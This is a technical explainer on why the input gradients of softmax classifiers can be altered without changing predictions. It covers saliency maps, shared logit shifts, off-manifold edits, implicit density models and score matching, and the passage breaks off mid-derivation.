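# Why input gradients of neural networks can be changed without changing predictions

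## Input gradients, softmax outputs and the data manifold

The input gradient of a neural network is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the input. Each number is the rate at which a chosen output changes when that coordinate changes slightly. For an image classifier, the coordinates are pixel values, so the gradient can be displayed as a picture. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used such pictures to explain individual predictions, reasoning that a pixel with a large gradient must have mattered to the result.

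Two results from 2020 make that reasoning less secure. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how to alter a classifier's gradients at will by adding the same function to all of its class scores. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, did it by altering the classifier only at inputs that don't occur in real data. The first method keeps the predicted probabilities the same for every input, while the second keeps predictions the same only on real data.

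### From inputs to probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a vector of numbers, and returns one score for each class it can choose among. These scores are the logits, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. A logit can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class whose logit is largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

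pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …]

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 8 and 6 give the same probabilities as logits of 108 and 106. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes the direction in which all logits rise by the same amount as "invisible to the softmax".

Training usually measures a classifier's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

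Here is a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Two thermometers hang side by side, and x₁ and x₂ are their readings in degrees above the seasonal average. The classifier has to label the day warm or cold, and it uses these logits:

- warm: 3x₁ + x₂
- cold: 4x₁ − x₂

When both thermometers read 2, the logits are 8 for warm and 6 for cold, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is 0.13 if the day was warm and 2.13 if it was cold.

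The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, so the logit gradient for warm is (3, 1), whatever the temperature. The log-probability gradient is the gradient of log pᵢ. Since log pᵢ equals fᵢ minus the log of the sum of exponentials, its gradient is the gradient of fᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. For warm at the input (2, 2), this is (3, 1) minus (3.12, 0.76), or about (−0.12, 0.24). Reversing its sign gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the warm class.

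The two vectors lead to quite different explanations of the same prediction. The first thermometer has three times the weight of the second in the logit gradient, and it favours warm. In the log-probability gradient, the second thermometer has twice the weight of the first, and the first counts slightly against warm. Both calculations are correct, because one more degree on the first thermometer adds 3 to the warm logit but 4 to the cold logit, which lowers the probability of warm even though its logit rises.

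Explaining a prediction by its gradient therefore requires choosing an output to differentiate, usually the logit, which Anders and colleagues describe as the convention. One reason for this choice goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images that a network would score highly for a given class. They used the logit because a class's probability can rise just from a fall in the other classes' scores, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried the probabilities and found the resulting images less striking.

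*GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples when some kinds of input are missing, gives another reason. The gradient of the loss almost vanishes once a classifier is nearly certain. With both thermometers at 7, for example, the log-probability gradient shrinks to about (−0.0009, 0.0018) while the logit gradient is still (3, 1). This makes gradients harder to compare across inputs, but it matters less for ranking the coordinates of a single input, because the shrinkage multiplies every entry of the log-probability gradient by the same factor.

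### Saliency maps and the assumption behind them

Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the saliency map. They reasoned that if a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image (the first-order Taylor expansion), and that function's weights are the entries of the input gradient. So they computed the gradient of the class logit, took absolute values, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network.

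They had some evidence that the saliency maps showed where objects were. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no object locations. They used its saliency maps to start a colour-based segmentation, drew boxes around the segments, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which did train on object locations. Some of this performance came from the segmentation step, but that step would have had little useful input if the maps had been noise.

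The method is still in everyday use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches that a pixel with a large gradient is one the network is "looking at". *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) describes saliency maps as among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers.

A saliency map is one kind of attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as a vector that distributes credit for a prediction among the input features. Several other attribution methods take the gradient as their raw material:

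- Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its coordinate, which for the warm logit at (2, 2) gives (6, 2), two contributions that add up to the logit of 8.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each entry by the distance its coordinate travelled.
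- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

The last two methods each address a particular defect. Sundararajan and colleagues were concerned with flat regions. For example, a function of one variable might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay level. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output depends only on x. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x the full credit of 1. Smilkov and colleagues wanted to reduce fluctuations in the gradient over small changes in the input. They followed the gradient at one pixel between two images that no person could tell apart, both of which the network classified correctly, and found that it varied sharply.

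All these methods rely on the assumption that coordinates with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than coordinates with smaller ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated this assumption explicitly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* in order to test it, and they describe SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as each relying on a modified version of it. For a linear score the assumption is close to a definition of "matter", but for a deep network it is an empirical claim, and the examples above already give some reason to doubt it. The flat function has a zero gradient with respect to its only input, and the gradients of the thermometer classifier's logit and log-probability rank its two inputs in opposite orders.

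### Where real inputs lie

Two thermometers on the same wall give nearly identical readings. If they agreed exactly, every pair of readings (x₁, x₂) would fall on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. The classifier would also accept any other point in the plane, such as (2, −5), but no working pair of thermometers would produce one.

The diagonal is the data manifold in this example. In general, a data manifold is a low-dimensional surface, possibly curved, inside the much larger space of possible inputs, and real inputs are assumed to lie on or near it. At any point on the manifold, tangent directions run along it and off-manifold directions leave it at right angles. Here, moving in the tangent direction raises both readings together, and moving in the off-manifold direction raises one reading and lowers the other by the same amount.

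Every vector splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and an off-manifold part. The logit gradient (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies along the diagonal, and (1, −1), which lies across it. The first part, (2, 2), is the tangent projection of the gradient. Records of real days provide evidence only about this part, which describes how the warm logit responds when the temperature changes. The off-manifold part describes how the logit would respond if the thermometers began to disagree.

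For images, far more independent directions lead off the data manifold than along it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a set of artificial handwritten digits whose manifold they knew exactly, because a generator with ten adjustable parameters had produced every image. Each image had 1,024 pixels, so there were ten independent ways to change it slightly and still have a realistic digit, and 1,014 independent ways to change it that moved it off the manifold. If a space has d dimensions and the manifold has k, the projection of a random vector onto the manifold's tangent space has on average about √(k/d) of the vector's length. For these digits that is about a tenth, so a gradient with no relation to the data would point almost entirely off the manifold.

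Real data fit this picture only approximately. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, say that high-dimensional data often "concentrate near" low-dimensional manifolds, but that for realistic data the dimension is uncertain and the geometry can rarely be observed. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, say the manifold hypothesis is still debated. They also cite evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, and show that the standard estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension rises.

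Estimators can disagree widely even on easy data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight of them on 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels. Seven gave estimates between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. Even 85 is a small fraction of 784, so for simple images, off-manifold directions still greatly outnumber tangent ones. This may not hold for natural photographs. Bordt and colleagues observed in 2022 that the best generators of the type they used needed nearly as many internal dimensions as the image had pixels, which would leave hardly any off-manifold directions.

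Ordinary training computes the loss only at the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the classifier's behaviour off the manifold. Adversarial training also uses inputs near each training example. It searches within a small fixed distance of the example for the change that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. As a result, small changes to an input come to have little effect on the output. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, group adversarial training with gentler methods, such as training on inputs with random noise or penalising large gradients, and call the resulting models robust. None of these methods distinguishes between tangent and off-manifold directions when it penalises sensitivity.

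### Two meanings of "the same predictions"

Two classifiers might give the same probabilities for every possible input, including random noise and combinations of features that never occur in real data. Or they might give the same probabilities only on real data and differ elsewhere. No test on real data could distinguish these cases, because the two classifiers would have identical training, validation and test errors in either case.

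Srinivas and Fleuret use the strict meaning, which permits only a shared shift, where the same function of the input is added to every logit. Subtracting 3x₁ from both logits of the thermometer classifier changes the warm logit to x₂, with gradient (0, 1), which makes the first thermometer look irrelevant. The probabilities stay the same at every input, so the log-probability gradient does too.

Anders and colleagues use the looser meaning, which allows changes that are zero on the data manifold. For example, we can add 5(x₂ − x₁) to the warm logit alone. This term is zero whenever the thermometers agree, so every real day keeps its probability, but the logit gradient becomes (−2, 6). This time the log-probability gradient changes too. The tangent projection of the logit gradient is still (2, 2), whereas the shared shift had reduced it to (0.5, 0.5).

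| Classifier | Gradient of the warm logit | Log-probability gradient for warm at (2, 2) | Probability of warm at (2, 2) | Probability of warm at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (−0.12, 0.24) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3x₁ subtracted from both logits | (0, 1) | (−0.12, 0.24) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5(x₂ − x₁) added to the warm logit | (−2, 6) | (−0.72, 0.83) | 0.88 | 0.007 |

The last column shows the drawback of the looser meaning. If one thermometer breaks and reads 1 while the other reads 2, the original classifier assigns equal probability to each class, while the altered one assigns a probability close to 1 to the day being cold. Whether that counts as a change in predictions depends on whether anyone cares about such inputs.

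A requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues place on any attribution method has a similar ambiguity. They argue that two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs should receive identical attributions, and they note that gradients meet this requirement. This is true if "output" means the quantity being differentiated. If it means the probabilities, logit gradients can violate the requirement, as the first two rows of the table show.

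The literature contains four views of what input gradients can still measure. The first is that the gradient of a single logit carries no information about predictions. The second is that this gradient describes a model of the data that is implicit in the classifier. The third is that gradients mostly reflect behaviour that the data never determined. The fourth is that gradients correctly measure sensitivity, which people mistake for importance. These views differ on whether ordinary training leaves gradients arbitrary, whether gradients highlight the features a classifier uses, and whether robust training makes gradients more informative.

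## The view that a single logit's gradient says nothing about predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret presented their result in a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advised practitioners to avoid explanation tools built on logit gradients. Their argument is a few lines long and applies to every classifier that ends in a softmax, whatever its architecture or accuracy.

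### The proof

Take a classifier with logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and let g(x) be any differentiable function of the input. Build a second classifier by adding g(x) to every logit. Its probabilities are

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ

The factor exp(g) cancels at every input. The cross-entropy loss ℓᵢ for class i is −log pᵢ, so the two classifiers have the same loss everywhere, and therefore the same loss gradient. Writing that gradient in terms of the logits shows where g goes:

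∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding g to every logit contributes −∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, +∇g to the second, so these cancel. A single logit's gradient has no second term to cancel the change, so it goes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

Suppose the two logits are 2x₁ and 0. At the input (1, 1) they equal 2 and 0, and the first class has probability 0.881. If we add 50x₂ to both, the logits become 52 and 50, and the probability is still 0.881. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 50). A saliency map based on that gradient would give x₂ twenty-five times the weight of x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the probability at any input.

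Anyone who can edit the network can choose a single logit's gradient without changing the predictions. Adding g = q − f₁ to every logit makes the first logit equal some function q(x) and turns the others into q + fⱼ − f₁. If q is constant, the saliency map for the first class is blank for every input. If q(x) = a·x, where a holds the pixel values of a teapot photograph, the map shows a teapot for every input. As Srinivas and Fleuret wrote on their conference poster, this can happen even with a model that generalises perfectly. A shared shift can't change the difference between two logits' gradients, because it adds the same vector to both.

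Methods that build on the logit gradient have the same problem. In the numerical case, gradient times input gives (2, 50) after the shift. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same attributions, which correctly sum to the new logit of 52. SmoothGrad also gives (2, 50), because the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input.

The pixel perturbation test, a popular way of checking attributions, also fails when it is scored on logits. In this test, the experimenter overwrites the pixels that a map ranks lowest or highest and measures how much the output changes. Setting x₂ to 0 in the shifted classifier lowers the first logit from 52 to 2, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers it only to 50, so the test would confirm the wrong map. The probability stays at 0.881 when x₂ is set to 0 but falls to 0.5 when x₁ is set to 0. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend scoring the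 test by changes in probability or accuracy.

The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as the dot product of that class's weight vector and the final hidden activations. Adding the same fixed vector to every class's weight vector adds the same function of the input to every logit. An ordinary network can therefore produce many different shared shifts with its existing parameters, and the cross-entropy loss is the same for all of them.

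### The free part of a logit

Rearranging the expression for log pᵢ gives

fᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The first term depends only on the predictions. The second, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the same for every class. A shared shift adds g to the log-sum-exp and leaves the log-probability alone, and since g can be any function, so can the log-sum-exp. Someone who knew the classifier's probabilities at every possible input would still know nothing about this term. (Srinivas and Fleuret go on to read it as part of a model of the inputs.)

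In the example, the first logit of 2 is the sum of a log-probability of −0.127 and a log-sum-exp of 2.127. Its gradient is likewise the sum of (0.238, 0) from the log-probability and (1.762, 0) from the log-sum-exp. So in the unmodified classifier, 88 percent of the gradient comes from the log-sum-exp, which can be changed without changing predictions.

The log-sum-exp's share of a logit's gradient grows with the classifier's confidence. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. When one class has nearly all the probability, this average is nearly that class's logit gradient. Researchers often prefer logits because their gradients stay large when the classifier is certain. The decomposition shows that they stay large because of the log-sum-exp, the term that predictions do not determine. This seems a better argument against logit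 gradients than the teapot example, because it applies to classifiers that nobody has edited.

The proof shows that predictions don't determine the logit gradient, which is weaker than showing that the gradient is meaningless. A trained network has one particular log-sum-exp, and whether ordinary training leaves it arbitrary is an empirical question.

### An altered image classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made the edit to VGG19, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a class score to weight the activation maps of a late convolutional layer and displays the weighted sum as a heatmap over the image. For the edit, they summed the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum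 by 10 and added the result to every logit.

On a photograph containing a football, the original network's heatmap highlighted the ball, while the altered network's heatmap, computed from the logit, highlighted the upper left corner. For the class "maze", the original heatmap followed the lines painted on the grass, but the altered network's heatmap still highlighted the corner. A picture of a dog gave the same result. Heatmaps computed from the softmax probabilities were the same for both networks.

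The demonstration uses only a few pictures, which is enough here because the algebra already guarantees that the probabilities and their gradients can't change. It also shows that the edit takes little work, needing one extra connection and no training, whereas an earlier attack that Lerma and Lucas compare it with had to fine-tune the model. Further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a public model repository could make such a change and that users would struggle to notice, since every prediction would match the original.

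They also distinguish this failure from a better-known one. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark on its training photographs of horses. A heatmap that highlights the watermark looks wrong but correctly reveals a flaw in the classifier. The altered VGG19 classifies as well as before, but its heatmap misrepresents it.

### Outputs that a shared shift cannot change

The obvious reply is to keep using gradients and differentiate something else. Any quantity that can be computed from the probabilities alone is immune to a shared shift. One such quantity is the log-probability. Because the probabilities sum to one, its gradient equals

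∇log pᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)

Every term is a difference between two logit gradients, so ∇g cancels. The term for class i itself is zero, and the weights on the remaining terms add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in class i, as it did for the thermometers. In the example, the gradient is 0.119 × (2, 0) = (0.238, 0), with or without the shift.

The difference between two logits is also fixed by the predictions, since fᵢ − fⱼ = log(pᵢ/pⱼ), the log-odds between the two classes. Its gradient, ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ, has no factor that shrinks as confidence grows, and in the example it is (2, 0) at every level of confidence.

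In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas had argued for using probabilities. They reasoned that probabilities are the classifier's real output because training compares them with the correct labels. They also pointed out that the gradient of the loss can be recovered from the gradient of one probability but not from that of one logit. They made an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, where shrinking gradients cause trouble and logits may work better.

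They tried log-probabilities as a third option and found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps barely changed. This is expected because the gradient of pᵢ is pᵢ times the gradient of log pᵢ, so at any one input the two gradients differ only in scale, and heatmaps are normally rescaled before display. They did see a difference for a method that combines gradients from a series of inputs, since pᵢ varies along the series.

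Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives an example of each problem, using the classifier ResNet-18. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog, but the heatmap for the "tiger cat" probability did not. Cai proved that the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps, so evidence shared by the cat and dog logits cancels. But for a photograph of an axolotl, which the network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the heatmap for the probability vanished.

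Cai differentiates the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This restores the axolotl, but it also restores the free part, because a shared shift adds ∇g to the gradient of the sum, just as it does to the gradient of the logit. When the classifier is very confident, the log-probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the method reduces to the logit gradient. A safer choice would be the log-odds of the class against all the others combined, log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]. Its gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − pᵢ, which is a weighted average of the gradients of the logit differences. This gradient doesn't shrink as confidence grows, and a shared shift doesn't change it.

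Experiments on attribution quality haven't settled whether to use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods in the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities, methods in the Integrated Gradients family did better on logits, and plain gradient methods varied. Logits also led to better localisation for the Integrated Gradients family and plain gradient methods. Logit gradients include the free part, so the cases where they did better suggest that it was not pure noise in the networks tested.

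In some classifiers, a logit's gradient can't be changed without changing the predictions. A classifier for a yes-or-no question can use a single logit f and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Then f = log[p/(1 − p)], so the probability determines the logit and its gradient. Adding 50x₂ to f would change the predictions. A softmax over two logits gives the same probability as a sigmoid applied to their difference, so the second logit is redundant. With C classes, a softmax has C logits but only C − 1 independent differences, so the same shift can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. Fixing one logit at zero removes this freedom.

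### How language-model researchers choose an output

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) already uses log-probabilities instead of the usual logits, though it does so to match existing theory about training rather than to avoid the shift.

The same choice arises in research on language models. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final internal state with that token's unembedding vector, then applies softmax. To study how the model reached an answer, researchers usually differentiate with respect to internal activations instead of the input, but a shared shift distorts those derivatives in the same way.

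The logit difference suits tasks with two natural answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. They ranked neurons by their contribution to the difference between the two logits, so a shift shared by both logits could not have affected the ranking. They found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

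A shared shift could also affect another experiment in the same paper. To trace how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, Arora and colleagues attributed the sum of the five largest logits and kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 percent of that sum. A shared shift adds 5g to the sum and 5∇g to its gradient. Even adding a constant 100 to every logit, which leaves the gradient unchanged, would raise the threshold by 2.5 and exclude some neurons. The same group's *ADAG* (2026) automates the tracing and the labelling of neurons, and it also starts from the sum of the top logits.

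This doesn't undermine their main finding about the Dallas question. They tested the selected neurons by changing the neurons' activations and observing the model's answers. When they suppressed the neurons associated with Texas, the model named the capitals of other states. Adding the same amount to every logit can't change which token has the highest logit, so this evidence holds even if using a different output would have selected somewhat different neurons.

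Attribution graphs use another remedy. The calculation for an output token starts from that token's unembedding vector minus the mean of all the unembedding vectors, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show the steps by which a model arrives at a token. The nodes are input tokens, active internal features, error terms and output logits, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To make these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues replace parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.

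Subtracting the mean unembedding vector from a token's unembedding vector removes the shared shift exactly. Adding the same vector v to every unembedding vector also adds v to their mean, so v cancels. The resulting logit is the token's original logit minus the average logit, which equals the average difference between the token's logit and the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary.

That average gives an implausible alternative the same weight as a plausible one, which affects what the graph shows. Hanna and Ameisen studied how the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model writes "an" because it already represents the word "accountant", but only a small part of the total influence on the output passed through features for that planned word. They suggest that much of the rest passed through features that predict an article and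 raise both "a" and "an".

Mean-centring barely changes the credit such features get. Suppose a feature raises only the logits of "a" and "an", by 3 each, in a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The mean rises by 0.06, so the feature still gets credit for 2.94 of the logit for "an". It gets no credit for the difference between "an" and "a". Both results are correct, because the first explains why the model chose "an" over an average token and the second explains why it chose "an" over "a". Mean-centring removes the shared shift, but only the person asking can decide which alternative the explanation should address.

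### The sine-wave rejoinder

Srinivas and Fleuret anticipated the move to loss gradients and argued against them too. Adding a sine wave of tiny height ε and very high frequency m to the loss changes the loss by at most ε anywhere. But the wave's slope reaches mε, so raising the frequency can change the gradient by any amount. If the input has D coordinates, the changes across all of them can add up to mεD.

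Adding the wave to one logit instead of to the loss keeps the probabilities valid. Let the first logit be 2x₁ + 0.001 sin(100,000(x₂ − 1)) and the second be 0. The wave changes no probability by more than 0.00025 at any input, and changes none at (1, 1), but it changes the first logit's gradient there from (2, 0) to (2, 100). The logit difference has the same gradient, because the second logit has no matching wave to cancel this one.

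| Quantity measured at (1, 1) | Original | 50x₂ added to both logits | Sine wave added to the first logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 50) | (2, 100) |
| Log-probability gradient | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 11.9) |
| Gradient of the logit difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 100) |
| Slope of the logit difference between points 0.01 either side | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.08) |

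The last row shows one solution, which is to measure the slope over a step much longer than the wave. The ups and downs then nearly cancel, and what remains can't exceed the wave's height divided by the step's length. This wouldn't help with the shared shift if the output were a single logit, because 50x₂ has the same slope over any distance.

The other solution is to assume that the network is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The wave's slope swings from 100 to −100 as x₂ moves by 0.00003, and its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) reaches m²ε, or ten million. Any reasonable L is below ten million, so the assumption excludes the wave.

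If two classifiers have logit differences that agree to within ε, and each logit difference has curvature at most L, then the gradients of those logit differences can differ by at most 2√(εL) in any direction. To see why, let s be the slope, at some input and in some direction, of one logit difference minus the other. This function has curvature at most 2L, so between a point a distance t behind the input and one a distance t ahead, it must rise by at least 2st − 2Lt². But it stays between −ε and ε, so it can't rise by more than 2ε. Taking t = √(ε/L) gives s ≤ 2√(εL). With ε = 0.001 and L = 10, the gradients can differ by at most 0.2 in any direction. This bound requires the classifiers to agree at points up to 0.01 away on either side of the input along that direction, which agreement on real data alone doesn't ensure.

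Real networks meet the assumption to varying degrees. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are piecewise linear. Their gradients jump at the boundaries between pieces, so strictly speaking no finite L satisfies the assumption. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that ordinary training with a larger learning rate (bigger weight updates at each step) tends to produce classifiers with lower curvature with respect to the input.

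Srinivas and Fleuret also raise a problem with loss gradients that smoothness doesn't resolve. The loss gradient is close to zero for a confident prediction, so a little noise, such as the randomness of training, could swamp it. This would be a serious problem if the noise entered after the softmax, but training adjusts weights that come before the softmax, so the noise enters through the logits. With two classes, the log-probability gradient is 1 − pᵢ times the gradient of the logit difference, so any noise in that difference shrinks by the same factor as the signal.

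## The view that gradients describe an implicit model of the data

The saliency maps of ordinary networks often show rough outlines of the objects in the picture. This is puzzling because the training loss doesn't reward such outlines, and a network could make the same predictions with logit gradients that look like static. Srinivas and Fleuret, who raised this puzzle, argue that a classifier's logits also form a model of what its inputs look like, and that ordinary training happens to make this model fairly accurate. On this view, a logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of a class, which the classifier need not label more confidently.

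### Logits as log-densities

A probability density assigns every possible input a non-negative number, higher where inputs are more common, and integrates to one. If the exponential of a function has a finite integral over all inputs, written Z, then dividing the exponential by Z gives a density. Models built this way are called energy-based models. The energy is the function with its sign reversed, so common inputs have low energy.

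Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this construction to logits. They defined the joint density of an input x and a class i as

p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for inputs alone:

p(x) = Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Z

Dividing p(x, i) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the softmax probability, so this density model agrees with the classifier's predictions. Under the model, the free part of a logit, the log-sum-exp, equals log p(x) plus a constant, so it measures how common the input is.

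The density of inputs within class i is p(x, i) divided by the overall share of class i. That share doesn't depend on x, so log p(x | i) equals fᵢ(x) plus a constant, and differentiating gives

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇fᵢ(x)

In density modeling, the score is the gradient of a log-density with respect to the input. The logit gradient is therefore the score of the implicit density model for that class.

Describing an implicit model of the data differs from explaining a prediction, because two classifiers can make the same predictions when only one of them models the data. Suppose warm and cold days are equally common, and thermometer readings x are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 on warm days and −1 on cold days. The correct log-odds of warm are then 2x. A classifier with logits x and −x gets these log-odds exactly right, but its logits aren't log-densities, even up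 to a constant, because exp(x) and exp(−x) have infinite integrals. Adding −(x² + 1)/2 to both logits leaves the predictions unchanged and gives −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2, which are the true log-densities up to a constant.

At a reading of 3, the gradient of the log-odds is 2 in both classifiers, because a higher reading is stronger evidence of a warm day. The gradient of the warm logit is 1 in the original classifier and −2 in the shifted one. −2 is the correct score, because 3 is high even for a warm day and a lower reading would be more typical. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proved a version of this for any number of classes and dimensions. When every class is a round bell curve, the score for a class points at the class's centre, while the gradient of its probability combines differences between centres and may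 point to a region with little data.

These equations hold for any softmax classifier whose Z is finite, including one with random weights. To explain why saliency maps have structure, Srinivas and Fleuret must also hypothesize that the implicit density model of an ordinary trained network resembles the real distribution of images in each class.

Bordt and colleagues derived a geometric consequence of that hypothesis. If real images concentrate around the data manifold, their density falls off in every off-manifold direction, so at a point on the manifold the log-density has zero slope in those directions. A logit with the right implicit density would therefore have a gradient tangent to the manifold. The warm logit of the earlier two-thermometer classifier does not. Its gradient is (3, 1), so its implicit density rises as the first thermometer starts to read higher than the second, although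 the first never reads higher on real days.

### What other tools measure on this view

Simonyan and colleagues generated images for a class by repeatedly moving an image along the gradient of the class's logit, a method now called activation maximisation. Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw samples from a density, is nearly the same, but it adds random noise to each small step along the score. Without the noise, activation maximisation climbs to a peak of the implicit density instead of sampling from all of it. Simonyan and colleagues got more striking pictures from logits than from probabilities, possibly because only the logit's gradient includes the gradient of log p(x), which leads towards typical inputs if the implicit density fits the data well.

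The pixel perturbation test also changes its meaning. If overwriting some pixels turns x into x′, the change in the logit is

fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) = log [p(x′ | i) / p(x | i)]

A test scored on logits therefore measures how much less typical of the class the image has become, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret call it a density ratio test. In the single thermometer example, overwriting a reading of 3 with 0 raises the shifted classifier's warm logit from −2 to −0.5, because 0 is closer to the warm average of 1. Judged by the logit, the reading would wrongly appear to be evidence against warm. It was the only evidence for warm, and removing it lowers the probability of warm from 0.998 to 0.5.

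### Score matching

To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks with better and worse implicit densities and compared the gradients. Fitting a density directly would require Z, an integral over thousands of pixel values. Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids Z by fitting the gradient of the log-density. It minimises

J = ½ E‖∇ log p_model(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

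where E is the average over real data. The data's own score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, let s be the model's score. Expanding the square gives ½E[s²], a term that doesn't depend on the model, and the cross term −E[s × (log p_data)′]. The cross term equals −∫ s p_data′ dx, and if the data density falls to zero at both ends, this is ∫ s′ p_data dx, or E[s′]. With many dimensions the result is

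J = E[trace(∇² log p_model) + ½‖∇ log p_model‖²] + constant

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density along each coordinate. Minimising it puts the data on sharp peaks of the density, and the squared-gradient term keeps those peaks from becoming too sharp. For example, suppose the data have mean 0 and variance v, and the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/a. Then J is −a + va²/2 plus a constant, which is lowest when the model's variance 1/a equals v.

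Computing the trace exactly is slow. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and each needs its own second derivative. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the trace with random noise v of standard deviation σ. To second order, f(x + v) − f(x) is ∇f·v plus ½vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the noise removes the first of these terms and turns the other into σ²/2 times the trace, so

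trace ≈ (2/σ²) × average of [f(x + v) − f(x)]

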